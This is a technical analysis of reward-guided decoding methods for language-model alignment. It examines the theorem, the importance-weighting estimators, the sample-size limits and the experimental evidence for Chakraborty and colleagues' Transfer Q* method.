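The other part is the difference between the baseline model and guided decoding. A series of programs connects the two. The first follows the baseline model throughout, the next uses guided decoding for the first token and the baseline model for the rest, and so on until guided decoding picks every token. Consecutive programs differ only in how they choose one token, and the baseline model finishes the response in both, so the change in expected reward equals the change in that token's expected value. At each position, guided decoding maximises expected value minus α times the divergence from the baseline model. The baseline model has zero divergence from itself, so guided decoding's expected value must exceed the baseline's by at least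 α times guided decoding's divergence. Adding these lower bounds over all positions gives α h(x).

This half of the argument does not require the baseline model to be aligned to the target reward. If the values are exact, guiding any model this way gives an expected target reward at least as high as the model's own.

The proof of the second bound expands the log of the ratio between a response's probability under guided decoding and its probability under the reference model. The baseline model's alignment contributes r/β, and each of the T tokens contributes its value divided by α. The normalising constants can only reduce the total, because rewards are nonnegative and so every constant is at least one. The bound follows because no reward or token value exceeds r_max.

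### Testing the bounds with numbers

The model ρ* puts all its probability on one response, so KL(ρ* ‖ π_ref) is the negative log-probability of that response under the reference model. For a response of 300 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.85, the KL is about 50. The first term of the bound is then 5 with β = 0.1 and 0.5 with β = 0.01. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no gap can exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is vacuous. For this response, that happens with any β above 0.02, unless α h(x) brings the bound below 1.

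Chakraborty and colleagues describe the method as doubly robust, because the gap is small if β is small or if the reference model is already close to ρ*. The second condition is hard to meet for long text, because even an excellent answer is one of very many possible wordings.

The same proof gives a more useful bound when the baseline model is compared with a group of good responses instead of the single best one. Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses score at least 0.9. A model that draws only from that group has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6, from the reference model. With β = 0.1, the baseline model's expected reward is at least 0.9 − 0.46 = 0.44, and exact guided decoding can't do worse. This guarantee is still modest, but it doesn't weaken when a good answer can be worded in many ways.

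The bound on the distance from the reference model is also loose. With β = 0.1, α = 1, T = 128 and r_max = 1, it is 10 + 128 = 138 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). A model that always gave the same response would reach 138 nats only if the reference model produced that response about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. With the 2,048 tokens that Chakraborty and colleagues allow per response, the bound rises to 2,058 nats.

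A much tighter bound follows from the first half of the theorem, although the paper doesn't state it. Guided decoding gains at least α h(x) in reward over the baseline model, and it can't gain more than r_max, so h(x) is at most r_max/α. h(x) is also the KL divergence between whole guided responses and the baseline model's. The baseline model's alignment adds at most r_max/β. The total is at most (1/β + 1/α) r_max, or 11 nats in the example, for responses of any length. By the same comparison, 11 nats corresponds to one response in 60,000.

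Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the first term of the gap bound from 5 to 0.5 but raises the tighter distance bound from 11 to 101 nats.

The theorem gives little help in choosing α. The paper suggests the value that minimises α h(x), but since the bound subtracts this term, it is tightest where α h(x) is largest. Even that value need not give the highest reward. Take a single choice between two tokens with values 1 and 0, to which the baseline model gives equal probability:

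| α | Expected reward | Actual gain over the baseline model | Guaranteed gain, α h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

The guarantee is best near the middle, while the actual reward keeps rising as α falls.

These results assume exact token values and random draws from the reweighted distribution over the full vocabulary. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores sampling error, and say that extending it to finite samples is standard. The published algorithm differs considerably from the procedure in the theorem, because it runs one rollout for each of ten candidate tokens and picks the highest-scoring one.

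### What remains to be gained from a perfectly aligned model

The theorem assumes that the baseline model is the exact optimum for the target reward. If it is optimal at the β the user wants, it is already the target model. The user can sample from it directly, and no decoding method can improve on it under the KL-penalised objective. Guided decoding can still raise the reward, but only by moving further from the reference model than the penalty justifies.

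At the level of whole responses, multiplying the baseline model's probabilities by exp(r/α) gives

π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β) exp(r/α) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β′), with 1/β′ = 1/β + 1/α

before normalisation. The result is the optimum for a weaker penalty. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, β′ is 0.091, a small change. With β and α both at 0.1, β′ is 0.05.

Direct transfer only approximates this, because it works on tokens and exponentiates averages. For example, suppose the reference model gives equal probability to the long shot from the earlier table and to a safe token that always leads to a score of 0.5. With β = 0.1, the aligned baseline model picks the long shot 13% of the time. Direct transfer with α = 0.1 raises this to 94%, and the exact optimum for β′ = 0.05 is 96%. The safe token was preferable under the original penalty, but the additional decoding reverses that preference.

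A user may have good reason to weaken the penalty. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider a political question to which the base model gives a slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%. The user values the neutral answer at 2 and the slanted one at 1. With β = 1, the optimal aligned model still gives the slanted answer 77% of the time, because the penalty preserves most of the base model's bias. Wang and colleagues propose changing the reward to 3 for the neutral answer and 0 for the slanted one, which raises the neutral share from 23% to 69%. If the two answers begin with different tokens, direct transfer with α = 0.5 gives the same 69%, because 1/β′ = 1 + 2 = 3.

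With more than two responses, the methods differ. Direct transfer multiplies all differences in reward by the same factor. Wang and colleagues prove that if the changed reward must stay between 0 and a limit B, the user does best by giving B to responses whose original reward is above a threshold and 0 to those below it. The threshold is the resulting model's average original reward for that prompt. They impose the limit because pushing too hard for reward can produce incoherent text that scores well.

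Guided decoding can also make up for incomplete training. Suppose the developer meant to reach the optimum for β = 1 in the political example, but training stopped halfway, at the optimum for β = 2. The model then gives the neutral answer 15% of the time instead of 23%. Direct transfer with α = 2 makes up the difference exactly, because 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The same setting would push a fully trained model past the target, to 33%. Average reward rises in both cases, so the user also has to measure the distance from the reference model to tell them apart.

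In practice, direct transfer probably does some repair. Chakraborty and colleagues train baseline models with DPO, then guide them with separately trained reward models. DPO training doesn't use those reward models' scores, so a baseline is unlikely to be exactly optimal for the reward model that guides it.

### Adding a reward and replacing one

A program can run direct transfer just as easily when the baseline model is aligned to something else. It will sample the same rollouts and score them with the target reward. At the level of whole responses, it then aims at

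π_ref(y|x) exp[r_BL(x, y)/β + r(x, y)/α]

before normalisation. The old reward is still in the exponent, and the program has added the new one to it. The target model, by contrast, has only r/β in the exponent.

In the earlier example, A is a vague reply, B is a thorough and fairly plain explanation, and C is a very plain sentence with no helpfulness score. If each begins with a different token, the values in direct transfer are exact. The results below use β = α = 0.5.

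| Model | A | B | C | Average helpfulness | Average plainness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Baseline model | 17% | 76% | 7% | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Plainness added | 6% | 75% | 18% | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Plainness as a replacement | 18% | 29% | 53% | 0.29 | 0.68 |

Adding the reward loses almost no helpfulness and achieves about half of the possible gain in plainness. Replacing it achieves the full gain, but helpfulness falls back to roughly the reference model's level.

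With a smaller α, guided decoding still adds the new reward to the old one instead of replacing it. At α = 0.1, it would give C 93% of the time, for an average plainness of 0.97. That exceeds the target model's 0.68 because the stronger push toward plainness outweighs the reference model's preferences as well as the old reward. Guided decoding's KL divergence from the reference model is 1.33, compared with 0.32 for the target model.

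The exponent also equals [r_BL + (β/α) r]/β, so the new reward's weight relative to the old one is β/α. If the developer used β = 0.1 and the user decodes with α = 1, one point of the new reward counts a tenth as much as one point of the old. If the user sees little effect, the cause may be too small a weight rather than poor rollouts.

Addition suits a user who wants to keep what the baseline model already does well, as the hospital probably does. It also suits safety. Chittepu and colleagues combine rewards as r − λc, where r measures helpfulness, c is a safety cost and λ is the weight on that cost. A user could get the same combination by guiding a helpful model with −c as the new reward, with λ equal to β/α.

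Chittepu and colleagues also show how to choose λ. The user sets a limit on the average cost and collects a small set of prompts. For the exact optimum, the average cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search finds the value that just meets the limit. The guarantee applies to methods that select whole responses. For token-by-token decoding, they consider the chosen λ a principled heuristic, so the user should check the cost of the generated text.

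Replacing the old reward is appropriate when it works against what the user wants. A model aligned to a reward for long, thorough answers is a poor starting point for a two-line summary, because its rollouts and starting probabilities all favour length. Adding a reward for brevity would only produce a compromise. The theorem's bound on the gap no longer applies either, since its first step requires a baseline model that is optimal for the target reward. The only remaining guarantee is of doing no worse than the baseline model on the target reward. To aim at brevity alone under the original penalty, the program has to remove r_BL/β from the exponent, which requires either the baseline reward or the probabilities of both models.

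## Indirect transfer: reweighting the aligned model's continuations

With direct transfer, the baseline reward still affects the result. Indirect transfer is meant to remove this effect by weighting each of the baseline model's rollouts according to how much more or less likely the target model would be to generate it.

### One weighted rollout for each candidate token

The program wants the average target reward of the target model's continuations after a token z. Nobody can sample those continuations, so the method rewrites the average as one over the baseline model's continuations τ:

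Σ π_r(τ|s, z) r(τ) = Σ π_BL(τ|s, z) · W(τ) · r(τ), with W(τ) = π_r(τ|s, z) / π_BL(τ|s, z)

r(τ) is the target reward of the complete response that ends in τ. The two sides are equal because π_BL cancels. This is importance sampling. By the change-of-reward equation, W = w / E[w|s, z], where w is exp(reward gap/β) and E[w|s, z] is the average of w over the baseline model's rollouts after z.

Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm follows the same steps as direct transfer, except that it multiplies each rollout's score by W and uses the product as the token's value.

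In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the baseline model completes "Take" as B 92% of the time and as C 8%. If the rollout is B, the target reward is 0.5 and W is 0.368/0.949 = 0.39, so the estimate is 0.19. If the rollout is C, the reward is 1 and W is 7.79, so the estimate is 7.79. Over many rollouts, the estimates average 0.82, the correct value.

A single rollout therefore gives either 0.19 or 7.79, although the true value is 0.82 and no response scores above 1. If the program compares ten candidates like "Take", at least one gets the large value 58% of the time. With α = 1, that value multiplies the token's probability by about 2,400, so the program almost certainly picks that token. It then keeps the token but discards the continuation that produced the large value. The next rollout again comes from a model that writes B eleven times out of twelve.

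### The missing normaliser

The algorithm defines W as a ratio of probabilities for the continuation after z, so computing W requires E[w|s, z] for every candidate at every position. The derivation instead uses the ratio for the whole response, where the normaliser is the constant Z_r/Z_BL. An appendix to the conference version by Chakraborty and colleagues covers only this constant, and neither version explains how to estimate the normaliser after each token.

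The two ratios differ by the factor π_r(s, z|x)/π_BL(s, z|x), which compares how likely each model is to generate the text up to and including z. The part that comes from s is the same for all candidates, so it rescales their values and acts like a change in α. The effective decoding strength would therefore drift as the response grows.

Without the normaliser, the result depends on the arbitrary zero points of the two reward models. Adding a large constant to every baseline reward then shrinks all token values almost to zero, so the program reproduces the baseline model even though the target model hasn't changed.

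If the normaliser is estimated from the same single rollout, w is divided by itself, so every weight is 1 and the method becomes direct transfer. An implementation therefore needs either several rollouts after each candidate or a trained network that predicts the average weight.

### Where the next-token probabilities start

The derivation and the algorithm also start from different next-token probabilities. The derivation penalises departure from the target model, so its token probabilities are proportional to π_r(z|s) exp(value/α). In both the preprint and the conference version, the algorithm replaces π_r(z|s) with π_BL(z|s).

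This matters because W covers only the text after the candidate token and does not adjust the baseline model's preference among the candidates. The table shows the results for the three responses with α = 1 and exact token values, assuming B and C differ in the token after "Take".

| Distribution | A | B | C | Average target reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 17% | 76% | 7% | 0.45 |
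| Direct transfer | 11% | 78% | 12% | 0.50 |
| Indirect transfer, starting from π_BL | 8% | 80% | 12% | 0.52 |
| Target model | 18% | 29% | 53% | 0.68 |
| Indirect transfer, starting from π_r | 9% | 23% | 68% | 0.80 |

The algorithm barely improves on direct transfer here, even with perfect estimates, because once it has chosen the token that separates B from C, there is no uncertain text left to reweight. Longer responses leave more uncertain text to reweight, but the old model's preferences still affect every token. The conference version takes the highest-scoring token, so in this example it would always write B unless α were below 0.21.

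With a very large α, the published algorithm returns the baseline model, while the derivation's rule returns the target model. A user who raises α to be cautious therefore gets more of the old reward from the algorithm.

Following the derivation requires π_r(z|s), which is proportional to π_BL(z|s) · E[w|s, z]. W requires the same average weight, E[w|s, z], so a good estimate of it would close both gaps. A user who only wants the target model could stop at π_r(z|s), since the exact token-level form uses neither token values nor α. The derivation's extra factor, exp(value/α), moves the result beyond the target model, as direct transfer does with a perfectly aligned baseline. The published theorem covers only direct transfer, so it doesn't show which starting probabilities are better.

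### The zero point of the target reward

Even with a correct normaliser, one rollout per token makes the result depend on the zero point of the target reward. Suppose the program compares two tokens:

| Token | W | Reward | W × reward | After adding 1 to every reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "twice" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| "every" | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 2.40 |

"Twice" has the higher value at first, but "every" does after the change. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't affect the target model or W, so the ranking should stay the same.

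With exact averages, adding a constant c to the reward doesn't change the token probabilities. W averages 1 after every token, so every token's value rises by c, and normalisation removes the change. With a single rollout, a token's value rises by c times that rollout's W, which differs between tokens, so normalisation doesn't remove the change.

Negative scores make this worse. If two rollouts both score −1, a W of 2 gives −2 and a W of 0.5 gives −0.5, so the token whose continuation the target model favours gets the lower value.

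A simple fix is to subtract a reference score b before weighting and add it back afterwards, which gives the value b + W(r − b). If b is the average score of the current rollouts, adding a constant to every reward shifts b by the same amount, so the ranking no longer depends on the zero point. In the example, b is 0.55 and "twice" leads by 0.73 to −0.15. Adding 1 to every reward raises both values by 1, so "twice" still leads, by 1.73 to 0.85. The weights remain as noisy as before.

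### How many rollouts the weights require

Averaging over more rollouts reduces the noise, but uneven weights make each rollout less informative. The effective sample size of n weighted rollouts is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size n_eff equals n if all weights are the same and falls to about 1 if one weight is much larger than all the others combined. As the number of rollouts n grows, n_eff/n approaches E[w]²/E[w²].

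If the reward gap divided by β is roughly normal under the baseline model, with mean m and standard deviation s, then E[w]² is exp(2m + s²) and E[w²] is exp(2m + 2s²). The effective fraction is the ratio of the first to the second, exp(−s²).

| s | Effective fraction | Rollouts per effective rollout, exp(s²) | exp(KL), which equals exp(s²/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 55 | 7.4 |
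| 3 | 0.01% | 8,100 | 90 |
| 5 | 1 in 72 billion | 72 billion | 270,000 |

If the reward gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 and β is 0.1, s is already 5, so these values of s are not extreme. Halving β doubles s, which reduces an effective fraction of 37% to 1.8%. In the A, B, C example, the effective fraction is about 23%.

The last column of the table comes from a less pessimistic theory. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that if log W varies little relative to its mean across the target model's responses, the number of samples required is roughly exp(KL(π_r ‖ π_BL)). This KL divergence is the mean of log W under the target model, which is s²/2 for normal gaps.

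The effective fraction is lower because it depends on squared weights, which a few enormous but very rare values can dominate. The KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, so it is less sensitive to them. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the two measures can differ without limit. In some problems the mean squared error is infinite even though the KL divergence is finite.

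The threshold is only a rough estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis allow the exponent to vary by an amount comparable to the spread of log W. For s = 5, an exponent between 7.5 and 17.5 gives between 1,800 and 40 million rollouts. In the A, B, C example, exp(KL) is only 2.2, but two responses from the baseline model would miss C 87% of the time. Accuracy above the threshold may also improve slowly. According to *Beyond exponential tilting*, one term of the error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that term takes sixteen times as many samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find the tightest bounds, so actual errors may be smaller.

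Their proof that fewer samples are not enough is relevant to the missing normaliser. The hardest function to estimate is the constant 1, whose importance-sampling estimate is the average of the normalised weights. With too few rollouts, this average is probably well below 1 because the heavy weights haven't been sampled yet. A program estimating E[w|s, z] from the same rollouts would therefore usually underestimate it.

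Long responses make the problem worse. Suppose a response contains 100 independent choices between a plain and a technical word. The baseline model picks the plain word half the time, and the target model picks it 70% of the time. The KL divergence is then 8.2, so Chatterjee and Diaconis's threshold is about 3,700 responses, while a calculation based on variance gives 2.8 million. With 300 such choices, their threshold rises to about 50 billion. Weighted rollouts are therefore least reliable at the start of a response, when most of the text is still unwritten.

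Rare outcomes can require even more samples. Suppose the hospital wants to know how often the target model would give a wrong dose, and the true rate is one in a thousand. The number of samples needed to estimate that rate with a small relative error depends on the KL divergence from the baseline model to the target model's wrong-dose responses alone. If the baseline model makes each of these errors as often as the target model does, the threshold is 1,000 responses. If it makes each of them ten times as often, the threshold is 100. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) notes that the underlying bounds are more precise than the threshold because they also account for the spread of log W.

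### Checking whether the sample was large enough

The effective sample size computed from a batch can be misleadingly high when the batch lacks responses with large weights. Suppose five responses from the baseline model are one A and four Bs. The formula gives an effective sample size of 4.0, or 79% of the batch, although the true fraction is 23%. C has a large weight, but this can't be detected from a batch that contains no C.

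Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that, for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the variance estimated from the samples will probably fall within that tolerance, however different the two distributions are. In their simulation of the case with 100 choices, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small for samples of up to a million, even where the actual error was large. They suspect, but don't prove, that checks based on normalised weights have the same weakness.

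They suggest computing the largest weight's share of the total, averaging it over repeated batches, and accepting the sample size if the average is below a threshold such as 1%. In the batch above, A has 40% of the total weight, so the check correctly rejects the batch. No batch of fewer than 100 rollouts can pass at 1%, because the largest of n weights is at least 1/n of the total. The check can also wrongly accept a sample size, for instance when one very heavy response is so rare that none of the batches contains it.

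### Averaging several rollouts after each token

The most direct repair is to draw several rollouts after each candidate and normalise their weights within that group:

value(z) = Σ wᵢ rᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This is a weighted average of observed rewards, so it can't exceed the highest reward in the group. Adding a constant to the target reward now raises every token's value by that constant, and adding a constant to the baseline reward has no effect. The average of the wᵢ also estimates E[w|s, z], which the program needs in order to start from the target model's next-token probabilities.

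Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, note that estimates of this kind are biased toward the baseline model's own average. Suppose the program draws ten rollouts after "Take". If one of them is C, the estimated value is 0.85, close to the correct 0.82. But 42% of the time all ten are B, and the estimate is 0.5. With fifty rollouts, the chance of missing C falls to 1.3%.

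Chatterjee and Diaconis show that normalising the weights within the sample doesn't remove the need for exponentially many samples. With fewer samples, the responses with low weights will probably receive all of the estimated probability, even though the target model rarely generates them. Sampling ten rollouts for each of ten candidates also requires a hundred continuations for every token of the answer.

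### Resampling whole responses

A program can avoid using token values by drawing n complete responses from the baseline model and picking one with probability proportional to its weight w. This method doesn't require choosing α, and the program has scored the complete response it selects.

In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) study a general version of this procedure, in which the target distribution is a product of several models and exponentiated rewards, each raised to a power that may be negative. Indirect transfer is the case where the baseline model has power 1 and the selection score is (r − r_BL)/β. In the implicit-reward form, the baseline model has power 0, the reference model has power 1, and the selection score is r/β + log π_ref − log π_BL. They show that the KL divergence from the intended distribution to the one the procedure produces falls in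 proportion to 1/n.

That rate can hide a large constant. For a response y with W = π_r(y|x)/π_BL(y|x), Jensen's inequality gives

P(program selects y) ≥ π_r(y|x) · n / (n − 1 + W)

The KL divergence is therefore at most (1/f − 1)/n, where f is the effective fraction. With f = 23%, the bound is about 3.4/n. With normal gaps and s = 2, it is about 54/n, so a bound of 0.1 requires about 540 responses. With s = 5, the bound is too loose to be useful at any practical sample size.

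In the A, B, C example, the method returns C about 35% of the time with ten responses and about 50% with a hundred, compared with 53% under the target model. As with best-of-N, the program can't steer a response while the baseline model is still writing it.

### Capping or softening the weights

Truncation limits the noise by replacing every weight above a cap c with c. After "Take", a cap of 2 reduces C's weight from 7.39 to 2 and raises the effective fraction from 19% to 56%. With many rollouts, the estimated value would settle at 0.66, between the baseline model's 0.54 and the correct 0.82.

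This bias doesn't disappear with more rollouts, because the cap changes the target. Capping w at c treats every reward gap above β log c as if it were β log c. In the example, the program stops distinguishing between gaps above 0.35. The cap affects responses that score much better on the target reward than on the baseline reward, which are the ones the user is looking for. The cap also has to be set relative to the average weight, since the zero points of the reward models are arbitrary.

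Tempering raises all the weights to a power t between 0 and 1, which weakens their effect. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) presents it as an alternative to drawing more samples, since it brings the target closer to the distribution being sampled. For normal gaps, tempering multiplies s by t. With s = 5, a user who can draw only 20 rollouts would need t of about 0.5 to meet the exp(KL) threshold.

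The result is easier to interpret than with a cap:

π_BL exp[t(r − r_BL)/β] ∝ π_ref exp{[(1 − t) r_BL + t r]/β}

Tempering therefore aims at a model aligned to a weighted average of the two rewards. With t = 0.5 in the A, B, C example, the effective fraction for whole responses rises from 23% to 70%, and the intended distribution becomes 21% A, 56% B and 23% C. The average target reward falls from 0.68 to 0.51, but helpfulness rises from 0.29 to 0.56. A hospital that wants to keep some helpfulness might prefer this model.

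### Resampling while the text is being written

Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights gradually, so that the program can drop poor responses before they are finished. Zhao and colleagues adapt a version called twisted sequential Monte Carlo to language models. It keeps K unfinished responses at once and uses a function ψ, the twist, to estimate how promising each one is. For indirect transfer with the baseline model as the starting point, the steps are as follows:

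1. Extend each response by one token z, drawn from a proposal distribution q, which can be the baseline model itself.
2. Compute the incremental weight of each response, [π_BL(z|s)/q(z|s)] · ψ(s, z)/ψ(s).
3. Draw K responses from the current K with replacement, in proportion to these weights. Promising responses may appear several times and poor ones tend to disappear.
4. At the final token, use the actual weight exp[(r − r_BL)/β] in place of ψ(s, z), and select a finished response in proportion to its final incremental weight.

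Zhao and colleagues prove that the best ψ is the average final weight over the starting model's continuations. Here that average is E[w|s, z], the normaliser missing from indirect transfer. They train a function to approximate it, using a method they call contrastive twist learning. The user has to train this function, but the language model's weights stay fixed.

Errors in ψ are less harmful than errors in the token values of indirect transfer. Each value of ψ is multiplied in once and divided out once, so it cancels over the whole response and leaves the true final weight. The estimate of the overall normaliser is therefore unbiased for any positive ψ. A poor ψ makes the method inefficient, because the program copies the wrong responses and needs a larger K to compensate. With a constant ψ and resampling only at the end, the method reduces to resampling whole responses.

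The benefit is greatest when the weight builds up over many tokens. In the example with 100 word choices, suppose K = 100 and ψ is exact. If the program resamples after every choice, its estimate of the normaliser is unbiased, with a standard deviation of about 42% of the true value. If it weights the same number of whole responses only at the end, the estimate is still unbiased, but its standard deviation is about 167 times the true value, which is too large for the estimate to be usable.

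Resampling helps less when the outcome depends on one token. After "Take", the baseline model proposes C only 8% of the time, so a small group of responses may include none with C for resampling to copy. Zhao and colleagues therefore also use ψ in the proposal, drawing tokens in proportion to π_BL(z|s)ψ(s, z). With an exact ψ, the program proposes C after "Take" 64% of the time, the same rate as the target model.

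Repeated copying reduces variety, since many of the K finished responses may share the same opening. Programs can limit this by resampling only when the effective sample size falls below a set level.

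## What the experiments found and what the method costs

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues tested both forms of transfer on models with about seven billion parameters. Transfer achieved a higher average reward than ARGS, controlled decoding or the baseline model on its own, but the way they measured the advantage makes its size hard to judge. Transfer also generates hundreds of times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and a user could generate that many with best-of-N instead.

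### Six tests of direct transfer

The tests of direct transfer used UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and Nectar, three public datasets of prompts with preference judgements. The last column of the table lists the language model each reward model is built on.

| Setup | Prompts | Reference model | Baseline model | Target reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B | Zephyr-7B | Mistral-7B |
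| 2 | HH-RLHF | Pythia-6.9B | Pythia-6.9B after DPO | Pythia-6.9B |
| 3 | Nectar | OpenChat 3.5-7B | Starling-7B | Mistral-7B |
| 4 | UltraFeedback | Llama-2-7B | Tulu-v2-7B | Mistral-7B |
| 5 | UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B | Zephyr-7B | Gemma-7B |
| 6 | UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B | Zephyr-7B | Gemma-2B |

All six setups used k = 10 and α = 1, which gave the most diverse and coherent text of the several settings tried on the first. Diversity here means that a response rarely repeats the same run of words. Coherence is the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the response.

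Direct transfer had the highest average reward in all six setups, and on the Nectar prompts it also had the highest diversity and coherence. For a second opinion, Chakraborty and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score pairs of responses from 1 to 10, considering relevance, accuracy and insight. They report the share of 300 prompts on which the transfer response scored at least as high as the alternative:

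| Alternative | Setup 1 | Setup 2 | Setup 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS with the reference model | 86.67% | 72.00% | 75.34% |
| ARGS with the baseline model | 68.00% | 71.33% | 74.00% |
| Baseline model alone | 70.67% | 77.34% | 70.00% |
| Controlled decoding | 66.67% | 65.34% | 67.34% |

### Ties and sample size

These rates count ties as successes, so two equally good methods would each score 67% if a third of their comparisons were ties. Transfer scored about 67% against controlled decoding, so it won more often than it lost only if fewer than about a third of those comparisons were ties. The paper doesn't report ties separately, so readers can't check this. The result against the baseline model is stronger evidence for transfer, because ties would have to make up 40% to 55% of the comparisons for wins and losses to be equal.

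With 300 prompts, a rate of 67% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. But GPT-4 may have judged only 150 prompts, because all twelve percentages correspond to even numbers of prompts out of 300, which would happen by chance about once in 4,000 times. With 150 prompts, the margin would be about 7.5 points.

A judge model may also favour a response because of its position in the pair. Wang and colleagues randomised the order for this reason in their study of reward shaping, which used the same win-or-tie measure. The description of the GPT-4 test for Transfer Q* doesn't mention randomising the order.

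### Normalised rewards

The charts of average reward use a normalised score:

normalised score = (method's average − reference model's average) / (transfer's average − reference model's average)

The reference model always scores 0 and transfer always scores 1. This normalisation removes the arbitrary zero point and scale of the reward model, but it also hides how large the gains were. Suppose the reference model averages 2.00, controlled decoding 2.07 and transfer 2.10. Controlled decoding then has a normalised score of 0.7, the same as it would have if the averages were 2.0, 2.7 and 3.0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.03 means people prefer the response with the higher reward 50.7% of the time, while a lead of 0.3 means 57%.

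Chakraborty and colleagues also claim up to 1.45 times the average reward of controlled decoding. If this ratio compares scores normalised so that the reference model gets zero, controlled decoding achieved about 69% of transfer's gain over that model. If it compares raw scores, the ratio depends on where the reward scale puts zero. For example, averages of 2.9 and 2.0 have a ratio of 1.45, but adding 10 to both reduces it to less than 1.08. In the same sentence of the paper, they describe 67.34% as an improvement in the win-or-tie rate, although it is the rate itself.

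The same reward model guides the decoding and computes the average reward, so some of the gain may come from responses that exploit its errors. In one of the paper's sample prompts, the task is to find the next number in the sequence 2, 6, 14, 30, 62. The answer is 126, since each number is twice the previous one plus two. The transfer response describes a series in which each term is three times the last, and the responses from ARGS and controlled decoding are wrong too. In another prompt, the task is to output a 1 if an incident is a breach of protocol and a 0 if it isn't. The transfer response contains a long argument that it is a breach but never gives the digit.

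### The approximation of controlled decoding

The developers of controlled decoding had not made their code available, so Chakraborty and colleagues used an approximation without the small network that normally predicts token values. This may have put controlled decoding at a disadvantage, but the trained version is not reliably strong either. Wang and colleagues trained the network for Qwen3-8B and measured these average rewards:

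| Prompts | Unguided model | Controlled decoding | ARGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| SHP, another preference collection | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.26 |

In two further setups with Llama3-8B-Instruct, trained controlled decoding did not improve on the unguided model. ARGS beat controlled decoding in both Qwen setups, but in the 2024 test, where GPT-4 compared each method with transfer, ARGS did worse than controlled decoding. The ranking of these methods evidently depends on the models, the implementation and the measure.

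The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the starting probabilities from that of the rollouts, since the two methods differ in both. Some of transfer's lead must come from starting with a better model. The published comparisons don't include a test that isolates the benefit of better token values, which would start from the baseline model's probabilities and change only the model that generates the rollouts.

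### Six tests of indirect transfer

Four of the tests of indirect transfer used artificial target rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues altered a Mistral-7B reward model, for example by setting weights in its final layer to zero. That layer combines the network's features into a score, so zeroing weights removes some features from the score. They made two altered rewards for UltraFeedback, with Zephyr as the baseline model, and two for Nectar, with Starling. Nobody had trained a model for any of the altered rewards.

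Indirect transfer had the highest average reward in all four tests. Direct transfer uses the same rollouts without weights and did worse, which is the main experimental evidence that the weights help.

But the weights may have helped for a reason other than the one in the derivation. A weight of 2 doubles a rollout's score, which has the same effect on that token as halving α. Indirect transfer may therefore have pushed harder toward the target reward than direct transfer, even with α = 1 for both. Direct transfer with a smaller α might have done as well. A fairer test would compare the two at the same KL divergence from the reference model, but the paper reports divergence only for the first direct setup.

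It is unclear how well the weights matched the theory, because Zephyr's DPO training did not use the Mistral-7B reward model, which was the baseline reward in these experiments. The altered rewards also have no obvious meaning to a person, so an outside judge couldn't easily check the responses, and GPT-4 judged only direct transfer.

The other two tests used separately trained reward models:

| Prompts | Baseline model | Baseline reward | Target reward |
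|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Zephyr-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
| HH-RLHF | Pythia-6.9B after DPO | Pythia-6.9B | Llama-3B |

Indirect transfer again had the highest average reward. Chakraborty and colleagues stress that it did so even in the second test, where the two reward models' score distributions were very different. But reward models with different score distributions can still have the same preferences. For example, if one gives every response three points more than the other, their rankings are identical, and indirect transfer is the same as direct transfer.

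One specific reason for doubt is that the first test has the same prompts, reference model, baseline model and target reward as the fifth test of direct transfer. The paper therefore treats Zephyr as aligned to the Gemma-7B reward in one experiment and to something else in the other. Both reward models probably favour similar helpful answers. The hospital's problem is harder because it wants to replace a reward for general helpfulness with one that sometimes conflicts with it.

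### The number of tokens generated

For an answer of T tokens, the k rollouts at the first position have T − 1 tokens each, those at the next have T − 2, and so on. The total is

k × [(T − 1) + (T − 2) + … + 0] = kT(T − 1)/2

With k = 10 and T = 128, this comes to 81,280 tokens, or 635 times the length of the answer. Doubling the answer's length roughly quadruples the total.

| Answer length | Rollout tokens | Multiple of plain sampling |
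|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20,160 | 315 |
| 128 | 81,280 | 635 |
| 512 | 1,308,160 | 2,555 |
| 2,048 | 20,961,280 | 10,235 |

Rollouts that finish early reduce the number of tokens generated. The reward model must also score every rollout, which is 1,280 scores for a 128-token answer. If indirect transfer averages ten rollouts per candidate to stabilise the weights, it generates about 813,000 tokens for the same answer.

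Running the ten rollouts in parallel shortens the wait, but the program must still finish them before choosing each token. A 128-token answer therefore takes 8,128 sequential generation steps, about 64 times as many as plain sampling.

The paper gives maximum lengths of 128 tokens for the prompt and 2,048 for the response, but these limits may be swapped. A single 2,048-token response would require 21 million rollout tokens, and the sample responses are no longer than about a hundred words. One response in the May 2024 preprint by Chakraborty and colleagues breaks off in the middle of a short program, which also suggests a response limit near 128 tokens.

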